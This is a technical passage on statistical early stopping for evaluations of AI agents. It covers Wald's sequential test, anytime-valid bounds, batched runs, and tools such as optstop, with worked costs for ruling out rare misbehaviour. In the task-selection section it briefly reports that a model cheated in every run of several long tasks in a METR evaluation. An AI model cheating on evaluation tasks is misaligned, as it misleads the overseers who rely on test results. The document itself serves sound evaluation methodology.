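The statistician Abraham Wald devised a sequential test in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), and factories used it for quality control during the Second World War. Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The evaluator must choose four numbers in advance: an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk of error at each.

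Take an acceptable rate of 1%, an unacceptable rate of 5%, and a 5% risk of each error. The errors are rejecting an agent whose rate is 1% and accepting one whose rate is 5%. After each run, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio that Kaur calculates for clean records, extended to count failures as well. With *k* failures in *n* runs, it is

(0.05 / 0.01)^*k* × (0.95 / 0.99)^(*n* − *k*)

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.96. The evaluator rejects the agent if the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise starts another run.

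The thresholds follow from the error rates. The test rejects an agent only when its record is at least 19 times as probable for a 5% agent as for a 1% agent, so it rejects a 1% agent at most a nineteenth as often as a 5% agent. If it rejects a 5% agent 95% of the time, it rejects a 1% agent at most 5% of the time. The same argument in reverse gives the threshold for acceptance.

In practice, the evaluator can work from a short table instead of calculating the ratio.

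| Failures so far | Reject if the latest failure came by run | Otherwise, accept at run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

It takes about 39 clean runs to cancel the effect of one failure, so every failure delays acceptance by 40 runs.

A fixed plan with the same error limits needs 181 runs and accepts the agent if no more than four fail. At $125 a run, it costs $22,625. Wald's formula for the average length of the sequential test divides the average log-ratio at the end of the test by the average change per run:

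- For a 1% agent, 2.65 / 0.0247 = 107 runs, or about $13,400.
- For a 5% agent, 2.65 / 0.0413 = 64 runs, or about $8,000.

These averages are too low because the formula assumes the test stops with the ratio exactly at a threshold. A failure multiplies the ratio by 5, so it often jumps well past 19. Adding up the probabilities of every possible sequence of results gives the exact figures.

| | Fixed plan | Sequential test, Wald's approximation | Sequential test, exact |
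|---|---|---|---|
| Average runs for a 1% agent | 181 | 107 | 113 |
| Average runs for a 5% agent | 181 | 64 | 79 |
| Chance of rejecting a 1% agent | 3.6% | 5% | 2.9% |
| Chance of accepting a 5% agent | 4.9% | 5% | 5.0% |

The exact average numbers of runs cost about $14,100 and $9,800. Wald's figures are better treated as minimums. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates his proof that no test with these error rates can have a lower average. It also restates the later theorem by Wald and Wolfowitz that his test has the lowest averages of any test whose error rates are no higher than its own. A better stopping rule for these two rates can therefore save at most a few runs on a 1% agent and about 15 on a 5% agent.

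An evaluator can get part of the saving on bad agents without Wald's test by stopping the fixed plan at the fifth failure. That failure settles the result, so stopping there doesn't affect the error rates. For an agent that fails 5% of its runs, this reduces the average from 181 runs to about 99. Good agents benefit more from the sequential test, because the fixed plan can stop only a few runs early when there are hardly any failures.

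Published savings from sequential tests are worth recalculating. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to an agent that should pass 90% of its trials, with 80% as the unacceptable rate. It reports that a fixed test needs 109 trials, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. With the paper's error rates (5% for failing a good agent and 10% for passing a bad one), Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 in both cases, so the saving on a bad agent is about half, not the reported 69%.

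The length of a sequential test is also unpredictable. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 13% chance of needing more than the fixed plan's 181 runs. Tests can last longest when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. At a failure rate of 2.5%, the test takes 158 runs on average, although roughly one in 20 tests would still be undecided after 400. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* says that Wald's procedure is bound to continue forever when the true rate is in this range, and suggests this as a reason why few medical trials use it, but that is too pessimistic for an agent evaluation. The evaluator can cap the test at 400 runs and reject any agent still undecided. This can't increase the chance of accepting a bad agent, but it does increase the chance of rejecting a good one.

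The choice of the two rates matters more than these details, and it isn't a statistical question. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard for inspecting goods, sets its plans by a "producer's risk point" and a "consumer's risk point", which correspond to the acceptable and unacceptable rates, each with its risk of error. A developer and a regulator may well disagree about both.

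### How short a clean record can be

Evaluators usually expect every run to be clean, and in that case the sequential test takes more runs than a fixed plan. A fixed plan can exclude a rate of 5% after 59 clean runs, but the sequential test doesn't accept the agent until run 72.

No stopping rule can accept an agent after fewer than 59 clean runs and still keep the chance of accepting an agent with a 5% failure rate at or below 5%. An agent with failure rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of producing *n* clean runs, and a rule that accepts after *n* clean runs would then accept it. For a 5% failure rate, 0.95^*n* must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least 59. This minimum is the same however often the evaluator checks the results during testing.

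Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, in their work on chains of milestones, prove a general form of this result that also covers evaluators who adapt their plan as they go or choose the number of runs at random. An evaluator who tosses a coin to choose between 30 and 80 runs would average 55 runs, but would have an 11.6% chance of accepting an agent that fails 5% of the time (the average of 0.95^30 and 0.95^80). Because the curve (1 − *p*)^*n* flattens as *n* grows, the short tests add more error than the long ones remove. For a single failure rate of 5%, by the theorem, an agent that never fails has to complete at least 58.4 runs on average before the evaluator can certify it.

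The sequential test needs 13 more clean runs than the minimum because it also accepts some agents that have failed one or more runs. An agent that fails 5% of its runs has only a 2.5% chance of a clean record at run 72. The rest of the allowed error covers acceptance at run 112 with one failure (1.2%), at run 152 with two (0.6%) and at later points.

The 59-run plan has no such tolerance, so it rejects a 1% agent about 45% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the sequential test. The trade-off is larger in a hardware testing example from RAC, a reliability centre at the US Department of Defense. Its sequential test distinguishes a good type of device, which survives a trial 90.5% of the time, from a bad type, which survives 81.9% of the time. The risk of rejecting the good type is 12.8%, as is the risk of accepting the bad one. The test can't accept a device type until it has tried 20 devices,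 even if all of them survive. A fixed plan with the same risk of accepting the bad type could accept after 11 survivals without a failure, but it would reject the good type about two-thirds of the time.

Early stopping saves much more when failures appear. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example plans 299 runs to exclude a 1% failure rate and will reject the agent if any run fails. Stopping at the first failure can't change the result.

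| True failure rate | Average runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $2,500 |
| 1% | 95 | $11,900 |
| 0.1% | 259 | $32,300 |
| 0% | 299 | $37,375 |

Stopping at the first failure saves almost no runs for the agents that evaluators hope to certify. Evaluators also have to reject an agent once it fails. If they instead extend the test to 473 runs, the length at which one failure is allowed, the chance of passing an agent that fails 1% of its runs rises from 5% to 7.6%.

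Whether it is worth tolerating failures also depends on the budget. To distinguish an unacceptable failure rate of 1% from an acceptable rate of 0.2%, Wald's test needs at least 366 runs to accept an agent that never fails and 567 to accept one that fails once. With only 400 runs, the evaluator could therefore accept an agent only if its first 366 runs had no failures, and an agent with a 0.2% rate has a 48% chance of that. The plain 299-run plan would accept the same agent 55% of the time and cost less. For a 1% limit, Wald's test is useful only if the evaluator can afford to continue after a failure. An agent with a 0.2% rate needs about 550 runs on average, which cost about $69,000.

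### Bounds that hold at any stopping point

Wald's test decides between two failure rates that the evaluator specifies in advance. An evaluator who would rather report an upper bound on the failure rate can use an anytime-valid bound, which requires neither these rates nor a fixed number of runs. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The interval at which the evaluator stops therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing it, whenever they decide to stop. An ordinary 95% interval offers this chance only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

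The easiest way to construct such a bound is to imagine a bet. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) suggests testing a value by betting against it at odds that would be fair if it were correct. Suppose an evaluator starts with $1 and bets against the claim that an agent's failure rate is 5%. At fair odds, a winning $1 bet returns 1 / 0.95, or about $1.05, if it was on a clean run, and 1 / 0.05, or $20, if it was on a failure.

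If the failure rate is 5%, the evaluator's average wealth stays at $1, however they bet and whenever they stop. Their chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, because otherwise stopping at that moment would give them an average above $1. This is Ville's inequality. An evaluator who reaches $20 can exclude the 5% rate at 95% confidence, no matter how many times they checked the results. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same rule to tests of language models. The evaluator's wealth is called an e-value and measures the evidence against the claimed rate.

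The fixed plan and Wald's test can both be described as betting strategies that start with $1. The fixed plan corresponds to staking everything on a clean run each time, which reaches $20 after 59 clean runs but loses everything at the first failure. Wald's test corresponds to staking 99% on a clean run and 1% on a failure. This bettor earns 4.2% on each clean run and keeps a fifth of their money after a failure, so their wealth is always the reciprocal of Wald's likelihood ratio. They reach $20 after 73 clean runs, one more than Wald's test needs, because the threshold is 20 instead of 19.

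To get a bound instead of a verdict, the evaluator plays a separate game against each possible failure rate, all at the same time, and excludes any rate against which they have reached $20. They also have to decide how to bet without knowing the true rate. One option is to split the starting dollar among many strategies, each suited to a different true rate, and let the successful ones build up their winnings. How the dollar is split makes a large difference when failures are rare.

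| Method | Upper bound after 400 clean runs | Upper bound after 400 runs with one failure | Clean runs needed to exclude 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 0.75% | 1.18% | 299 |
| Anytime-valid, money concentrated on rates around 0.25% | 0.92% | 1.54% | 363 |
| Anytime-valid, money spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 984 |

The middle row weights each failure rate *r* in proportion to (1 − *r*)^399. After *n* clean runs, its bound is the rate *p* that satisfies

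(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 × 400 / (400 + *n*)

The fixed plan uses the same formula without the final fraction. To exclude a 1% rate, this anytime-valid bound needs 64 more clean runs than the fixed plan, which cost $8,000. In return, the evaluator can stop early, continue after a failure or extend the evaluation if the developer grants more time. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) stress in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that this freedom extends to stopping or continuing "for any reason".

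An even spread wastes nearly all the money on implausibly high failure rates, which would make it unaffordable to exclude a 1% rate. The evaluator has to choose the spread before the first run, because tuning it to the results would invalidate the guarantee. Howard and colleagues report that one of their confidence sequences is less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over a very wide range of sample sizes. Not every anytime-valid bound is this efficient. The one in the bottom row is three times the fixed bound.

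Committing to a maximum number of runs can reduce the cost. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes the usual threshold of 20 as potentially crude, and shows that a lower one can be valid if the evaluator never continues beyond a set limit. Wald's test above accepts a 5% agent 5.0% of the time if it can run indefinitely. If the evaluator instead agrees to stop by run 112 and reject any undecided agent, this falls to 3.7%, so the evaluator can lower the threshold slightly. Without a limit, there is little room to lower it, because wealth grows by only about 4% per clean run and can't overshoot the threshold by much.

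Betting also lets the evaluator choose each test based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this property to search for kinds of input on which a system fails, and the error rates stay valid however the auditor picks the next case. This works for finding out whether a problem exists, but if evaluators pick tasks they suspect will cause failures, the results no longer describe the failure rate on the original mix of tasks.

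### Runs that finish in batches

So far, each run has started only after the evaluator has seen the previous result. With ten-hour runs, this takes far longer than the 14 days allowed in the worked example. A clean record of 72 runs would take 30 days, and the average of 113 runs for a 1% agent would take 47 days.

With 20 runs in parallel, the evaluator gets results in batches. Clinical researchers handle this with group-sequential plans, which schedule a small number of interim analyses and set a stopping threshold for each. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two standard versions. Pocock's plan uses the same threshold at every analysis. O'Brien and Fleming's starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it as data accumulate, so early results stop the trial only if they are overwhelming.

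Analyzing results before a trial ends can require only a small increase in the planned sample size. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial in intensive care, planned three analyses using O'Brien and Fleming's method. The significance level was 0.15% at the first, 1.81% at the second and 4.37% at the last. The extra analyses raised the planned number of patients from 546 to 560, an increase of less than 3%.

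Wald's test also works in batches. The evaluator starts 20 runs together, waits ten hours for all of them to finish, and only then checks the ratio against the same thresholds of 19 and 1/19.

| Runs finished | Accept if failures are at most | Reject if failures are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | – | 3 |
| 40 | – | 3 |
| 60 | – | 4 |
| 80 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 |
| 120 | 1 | 5 |
| 140 | 1 | 6 |
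| 160 | 2 | 6 |

If the evaluator continues the pattern, this plan takes about 128 runs on average for a 1% agent and 96 for a 5% agent, costing roughly $16,000 and $12,000. That is 15 to 18 more runs than checking after every run, but the average test of a 1% agent takes 64 hours instead of 47 days. The error rates are also slightly lower, at about 2% for rejecting a 1% agent and 3.6% for accepting a 5% agent.

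The fixed plan's 181 runs would take 100 hours on the same 20 slots, so batches save both time and money. With 181 slots, the fixed plan would finish in ten hours, but the evaluator would have no chance to stop early. More slots therefore make the evaluation shorter but more expensive. The deadline can determine how many slots the evaluator needs. A two-day access window like Apollo's would fit four ten-hour batches of 20 runs, and the evaluator could accept the agent only if all 80 runs were clean. A 1% agent would pass about 45% of the time.

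An evaluator can instead refill each slot as soon as it becomes free and check the ratio whenever a run ends. When a result settles the test, up to 19 other runs are still in progress. Letting them all finish would waste up to 19 × $125 = $2,375. If the evaluator cancels them and they are halfway through on average, the loss is about half that, or somewhat less because the later hours of a run use more tokens.

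Refilling slots creates another problem because results then arrive in the order runs finish. The first results leave out slow runs, so they can understate the failure rate, as when a deadline cuts runs off. They will overstate it if the evaluator ends each run at its first failure. The evaluator can avoid both errors by adding results to the ratio in the order the runs started, even if this means waiting for a slow one.

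The order of the tasks matters as well. Wald's test assumes independent runs, and *Knowing When to Stop* lists a random order among the conditions for its own stopping rules. If an evaluator runs each of 40 tasks ten times before moving on to the next, the first 72 runs cover only eight tasks. An agent that always fails on 5% of tasks and never on the others would have a 66% chance of no failures in those runs, compared with 2.5% if the runs were independent. Running every task once before repeating any reduces the problem, but repeats are still correlated. Betting doesn't remove the problem either, because the odds on a repeat are no longer fair once the first run has shown how the agent behaves on that task.

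### Rates measured after an early stop

The share of failed runs when a test stops is a poor estimate of the failure rate. Under the 299-run plan that stops at the first failure, the observed rate is 10% if the failure comes on run 10 and 0.5% if it comes on run 200. For an agent with a true rate of 1%, the observed rate averages 4.6%, because an early failure gives a very high rate and the evaluator stops before collecting the clean runs that would lower it.

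Wald's test distorts the estimated failure rate in both directions. An agent rejected at its third failure has an observed rate of at least 6.25% (3 of 48 runs), even if its true rate is 1%. An agent accepted at run 72 has an observed rate of zero. A table of failure rates from evaluations that stopped early would therefore exaggerate the differences between agents.

Upper bounds have a similar problem. For 72 clean runs, the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.1%, but an evaluator who stopped there using Wald's test can only claim to have excluded a rate of 5%. The ordinary bound ignores the chance that the evaluator would have continued after a failure and accepted the agent later. An evaluator who wants to publish a number as well as a verdict should choose an anytime-valid bound before the first run and report its value at the stopping point, along with the stopping rule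 and the number of runs.

The estimated failure rate can be corrected exactly for one simple stopping rule. If an evaluator always continues until the fifth failure, with no cap on runs, dividing 4 by the number of runs before that failure gives an estimate of the failure rate that is right on average. With a true failure rate of 1%, the fifth failure comes after about 500 runs on average, more than the worked example allows.

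## Stopping tools made for model evaluations, and what they saved

Several groups have built tools that end an evaluation early, and most report large savings. These tools mostly estimate an average score or compare models. An evaluator trying to rule out a rare failure will save much less, because no stopping rule reduces the number of runs without a failure that are needed.

### How optstop works

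In August 2026, AISI released optstop, an open-source addition to its Inspect software. optstop divides an evaluation into groups, usually one for each combination of model and benchmark, and analyses the results at two levels as they arrive.

For each task, optstop calculates a credible interval for the success rate. This is a range that contains the true rate with a chosen probability (97% by default), given the results so far and the assumptions of the statistical model. It stops repeating the task once the interval is narrow enough.

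For each group, a second model combines the results of all the tasks. It allows tasks to differ in difficulty, but pulls the estimate for a task with few runs towards the group's average. This gives a credible interval for the group's average success rate. optstop cancels the group's remaining runs if either of two rules allows it:

- The precision rule requires the interval to be narrower than a target, such as 5 percentage points (±2.5).
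- The stabilisation rule is a fallback for intervals that shrink too slowly to reach the target. optstop fits a straight line through the most recent widths and stops if the line is almost flat and isn't getting steeper.

If neither rule applies, the group runs to the end of its plan.

Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, because a single success can matter a great deal in a test of dangerous capabilities. optstop therefore applies stricter stopping rules to groups with an estimated success rate below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target requires an interval narrower than 1 point. The stabilisation rule also requires a line five times flatter.

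Evaluators can try optstop on a finished evaluation or in "shadow mode", in which all the planned runs go ahead and optstop records where it would have stopped.

### What the validation measured

*Knowing When to Stop* reports a shadow-mode test in nine settings, one for each combination of score type (pass-or-fail, rubric or continuous) and performance level (low, medium or high). GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o answered public question sets in the pass-or-fail settings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks in the others. Each setting had about 200 items with 10 repeats, or roughly 2,000 planned runs, and a target width of 5 points.

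optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, with an average of 81%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened evaluations changed the score by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. Continuous scores gave the largest savings, with stops after 54 to 142 runs, because each score carries more information than a pass or a fail. Pass-or-fail scores saved 59% to 84%.

None of the nine settings involved an agent working for hours. The percentage saved also depends on how many runs were planned. The pass-or-fail settings used roughly 320 to 820 runs before stopping. With a plan of 400 runs, the quickest would have saved a fifth, and the slowest would have used all 400 before its interval was narrow enough. AISI says that leaner designs may save fewer trials, but that cutting even a few long, expensive trials can save substantial resources. In the worked example, cancelling 20 runs would save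 $2,500.

optstop's intervals also apply only to the tasks in the evaluation, not to new tasks of the same kind. When GPT-4o scored about 50%, optstop stopped after about 810 runs with an interval less than 5 points wide. Even 810 independent runs of different tasks would give a 97% interval 7.6 points wide. optstop's is narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In a separate simulation with moderate differences between tasks, 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

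### Rare failures under optstop

A target width of 5 points is far too wide for a failure rate below 1%. In a simple model that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 points after 68 runs without a failure. Stopping there would save the evaluator in the worked example $41,500, but they would know only that the failure rate is probably below 5%. Completing all 400 runs without a failure would have excluded rates above 0.75%. Meeting the safeguard's stricter 1-point target would take 348 clean runs, saving only 52 runs.

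The nine settings never triggered the safeguard, because the lowest success rate among them was about 5%. *Knowing When to Stop* tests the safeguard separately in an appendix, using artificial data, again with 200 items and 10 repeats. At a success rate of 0.65%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With the fivefold factor, it continued for 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. At $125 each, 910 runs would cost $113,750, more than twice the worked example's budget.

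That test raised the safeguard's threshold from the default 1% to 10%. With the default, an estimate of 2.7% would be too high to trigger the safeguard. If optstop uses that estimate for the check, the evaluation could stop at 120 runs, before the safeguard has any effect. Evaluators who expect rare failures may therefore want a higher threshold.

They also need to score a failure as 1 and a clean run as 0. With the opposite scoring, a well-behaved agent has a success rate near 100%, and the safeguard never applies. *Knowing When to Stop* defends this asymmetry by arguing that rare failures matter less for decisions when a model can clearly do a task. That argument is reasonable for measuring capability but wrong for measuring misbehaviour.

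Even with the right scoring, the group model for pass-or-fail results keeps a task's rate at or above 0.25%, so no number of runs without a failure would let optstop rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

The stabilisation rule could also stop an evaluation too soon when every run so far has been clean. After 400 clean runs, one more lowers the upper bound by only about 0.002 percentage points, but a total of 4,000 would lower it from 0.75% to 0.075%, so a nearly flat line shows only that the bound is falling slowly. With default settings, the rule would not have stopped any of the nine evaluations. The separate test of the rule used a slope threshold 100 times looser than the default, so it doesn't show how the default behaves.

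### Savings on a leaderboard

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's group-sequential method to a leaderboard of 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping when the 95% interval narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. A target of ±3 points required about 15% of the examples, and ±1.5 required about half. Stopping when extra examples added little precision saved 44%.

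An allowance of ±2.5 points is as wide as optstop's 5-point target. The full benchmark has 14,400 examples, so an 80% saving still leaves 2,880 per model, about seven times the 400 runs in the worked example. Measuring a 50% success rate to within 2.5 points takes about 1,540 independent pass-or-fail runs, which would save 89% for someone who had planned 14,400 but nothing for someone who could run only 400.

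Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the leaderboard's top 50. When two models differed by more than 2 points, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically went through the whole benchmark without showing a significant difference. An evaluator who doesn't care about such small gaps can set an equivalence margin, so that the comparison can stop once the difference is clearly within, say, 2 points.

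Sequential testing sometimes justifies more examples, too. An evaluator could reliably separate 55% of the pairs with a fixed 1,200 examples, and 76% with the sequential method.

The rule closest to a safety test stops the evaluation when a score is clearly above or below a limit. In one experiment, it discarded 86 models early for scoring below 60. But the experiments started with 600 examples, more than the worked example's entire budget allows. An evaluator could also set the limit at a 1% failure rate, but the rule assumes that the test statistic roughly follows a bell curve, an assumption that is unreliable with few or no failures. Wald's test doesn't need that assumption and is a better choice for such a limit.

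### Removing luck from poker matches

A poker agent can play well and still lose because of bad cards, so it takes many hands to tell which of two agents is better. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) combines anytime-valid stopping with AIVAT, an earlier method for removing some of the luck from each result.

When the dealer turns a card, AIVAT compares the agent's prospects after that card with the average over all the cards that could have come. It makes the same comparison for the agent's own random choices, then adjusts the result:

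corrected result = actual result − sum of (value after what happened − average value of what could have happened)

Suppose an agent wins $100 after a lucky card that was estimated to be worth $60 more to it than the average card. The corrected result is $40. Good and bad luck cancel out on average, so the corrections don't favour either agent even if the estimates are poor, but better estimates remove more luck. Li and colleagues show that the estimates can improve during a match, as long as the correction for each hand uses only information from earlier hands.

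They tested 15 configurations of language-model agents over 71,439 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. The corrections reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Without them, estimating average winnings per hand to within one big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) took a median of 74 times as many hands. Each hand costs 7 to 30 cents, so the corrections can save a lot of money.

But the 74-fold saving relies on an interval whose guarantee is only approximate, and only for large samples. When Li and colleagues resampled the hands, the interval's error rate averaged 7.1% instead of the intended 5%, and 12.4% for the corrected results alone. In a simulation with no true effect, the interval led to a false claim in 10% of cases, compared with 61% for an ordinary 95% interval checked after every hand.

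With an interval designed to give an exact guarantee, the saving was only 1.37-fold. Its half-width after *t* hands is always at least

4 × *B* × ln(2/α) / *t*

where *B* is half the range between the worst and best possible results, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A player could win or lose up to 200 big blinds, so *B* is 200, and getting within one big blind takes at least 2,951 hands however much luck the corrections remove. Li and colleagues describe even the 1.37-fold saving as only descriptive, because they have not proved that the corrected results stay within the same range.

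AIVAT needs a known game structure because it uses the exact probability of each card and of each action the agent could take. The card probabilities follow from the deck, but the evaluator has to record the action probabilities. AIVAT leaves the opponent's choices uncorrected because their probabilities are unknown. In a ten-hour software task, much of the luck comes from websites, servers and unexpected errors, and nobody can list all the alternatives with their probabilities. A developer might record the probabilities of the agent's words, but would still need good estimates of how each choice affects the outcome.

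The exact interval is also poor at ruling out rare failures. For results of 0 or 1, *B* is one half, and after 400 runs without a failure the formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of at least 1.8%, compared with 0.75% under the fixed plan.

### Choosing which tasks to run

An evaluator can also save money by running fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) selects tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% among agents that have already attempted them. A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, doesn't help rank them. The saving depends on how many tasks are in this range. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had only four, too few for the method to work reliably.

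Selecting tasks by difficulty suits comparisons between agents. The average score on the selected tasks isn't the average for the whole benchmark, so estimating the benchmark average requires a further adjustment. The method also needs results from earlier agents, which a new safety test won't have.

*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) avoids this requirement by testing fourteen selection strategies that don't use agents' results. It covers ten agent benchmarks with 45 to 607 tasks each and selects 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks. The saving in runs is therefore fixed in advance, and the study measures how accurately a selection estimates the success rate and, separately, how early it finds tasks the agent can't complete. Such tasks are common, with a median share across agents of 27% to 77% depending on the benchmark, so a strategy that finds them quickly may not help find misbehaviour that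 occurs once in 1,000 runs.

Selecting tasks could hide misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every run of several long tasks in METR's evaluation. A filter for middling difficulty would have removed those tasks if earlier agents had rarely completed them, and a clean record on the remaining tasks would be no evidence about the ones left out.

### Saving on grading

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, reduced the cost of grading instead. A cheap rater scores every answer, and an expensive one checks a random selection, with a higher chance of checking answers that the cheap rater is likely to get wrong. The estimate for each answer is

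cheap score + (expensive score − cheap score) / probability of a check

with the second term left out if no check takes place. Suppose the cheap rater gives an answer 0, the expensive rater has a 10% chance of checking it, and the check gives 1. The answer then counts as 10, to make up for similar errors in answers that the expensive rater never saw. This keeps the average unbiased.

In a comparison of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the method estimated the win rate to within a typical error of 5 points for about 40% of the cost of using only the expensive rater. Both raters were language models. With only the comparisons that seemed easiest and hardest to rate, the method needed about 50%. When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no data from a similar evaluation to set the probabilities, they had the expensive rater check the first 200 examples, which is half the total number of runs in the worked example.

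These savings apply only to grading. If a person reads every transcript in the worked example, cutting the $200 reading cost by 60% would raise the number of affordable runs from 161 to 263. With the example's usual $30 for grading and review, the same cut would raise the number only from 400 to 467.

Rare failures make selective grading less useful. With the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.1% failure rate used earlier, the cheap grader's scores are less accurate than assuming that every run is clean. Under the formula derived by Angelopoulos and colleagues, evaluators who check all runs with the same probability would then send every transcript to the expensive grader.

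Having a person read every run that a cheap grader flags, and only a few of the others, costs less than reading them all, but it can miss failures. Suppose the grader never notices a certain kind of failure, and a person has a 10% chance of reading each unflagged transcript. If this process finds no failures of that kind in 400 runs, it rules out only rates above 7.5%. The method can help rule out a rare failure if the grader reliably catches it and the savings pay for more runs.

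### Predicting how long a run will take

Evaluators could also allocate running time by predicting how much each task needs. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents PROBE, a method that sets an upper limit, before each task, on the number of interactions the agent will need. In the paper's experiments, the limit was meant to be high enough for 90% of tasks. PROBE then randomly chooses whether to run the task up to that limit or skip it, with probabilities set to stay within a budget on average. It carries unused budget over to later tasks and uses the results to adjust future limits.

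On recorded software engineering tasks, PROBE's limits were high enough close to 90% of the time, and they were lower than those of a comparison method that also corrected for unfinished runs. Lotan and colleagues don't report a percentage saved, since PROBE works within a fixed budget. PROBE could help an evaluator reserve slots and avoid spending too long on a stuck agent. But its guarantee holds only on average over many tasks, so it can be wrong much more often for one type of task.

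Lotan and colleagues suggest that the same approach could predict how many steps an agent takes before an unsafe act. This would not help with rare failures, because if an agent fails in 1% of runs, the other 99% never reach a failure, so no finite limit can cover 90% of runs. Lotan and colleagues also warn against treating PROBE's guarantees as a complete certificate of safety.

### Savings by aim

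Evaluators often want to measure success and misbehaviour with the same runs, and stopping early for one can make the estimate of the other less precise. In the worked example, about 97 independent runs would estimate a 50% success rate to within 10 points, and stopping there would save three-quarters of the budget. But if none of those runs contained misbehaviour, the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate would be 3.0%, four times the bound from 400 clean runs. An evaluator who plans to report both rates should continue until both are precise enough.

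| Method | Reported saving | Setting | Estimating an average | Comparing agents | Excluding a rare failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| optstop (*Knowing When to Stop*) | 57% to 97% of runs | questions and writing tasks, about 2,000 planned runs | yes, for the tested tasks | yes, if the gap is large enough | little or no saving |
| Group-sequential stopping (Arviv and colleagues) | 80% at ±2.5 points | image questions, 14,400 examples | yes | yes, mainly for gaps above 2 points | unreliable with few failures |
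| Removing luck (Li and colleagues) | 74-fold with an approximate guarantee, 1.37-fold with the interval designed to be exact | two-player poker | yes, for average winnings | yes | no |
| Tasks of middling difficulty (*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*) | depends on the share of tasks with 30% to 70% pass rates | agent benchmarks | only with an adjustment | yes | no, and may remove the tasks where failures occur |
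| Selecting tasks without earlier results (*Evaluating More with Less*) | 50%, 80% or 90% of tasks, fixed in advance | ten agent benchmarks | yes, with some loss of accuracy | only if the estimates are accurate enough | no |
| Selective grading (Angelopoulos and colleagues) | 50% to 60% of grading costs | comparisons of chatbot answers | yes | yes | only if the cheap grader catches the failure |
| Predicting run length (Lotan and colleagues) | none reported | software engineering, retrieval and instruction following | predicts the effort needed, not the score | not tested | no |
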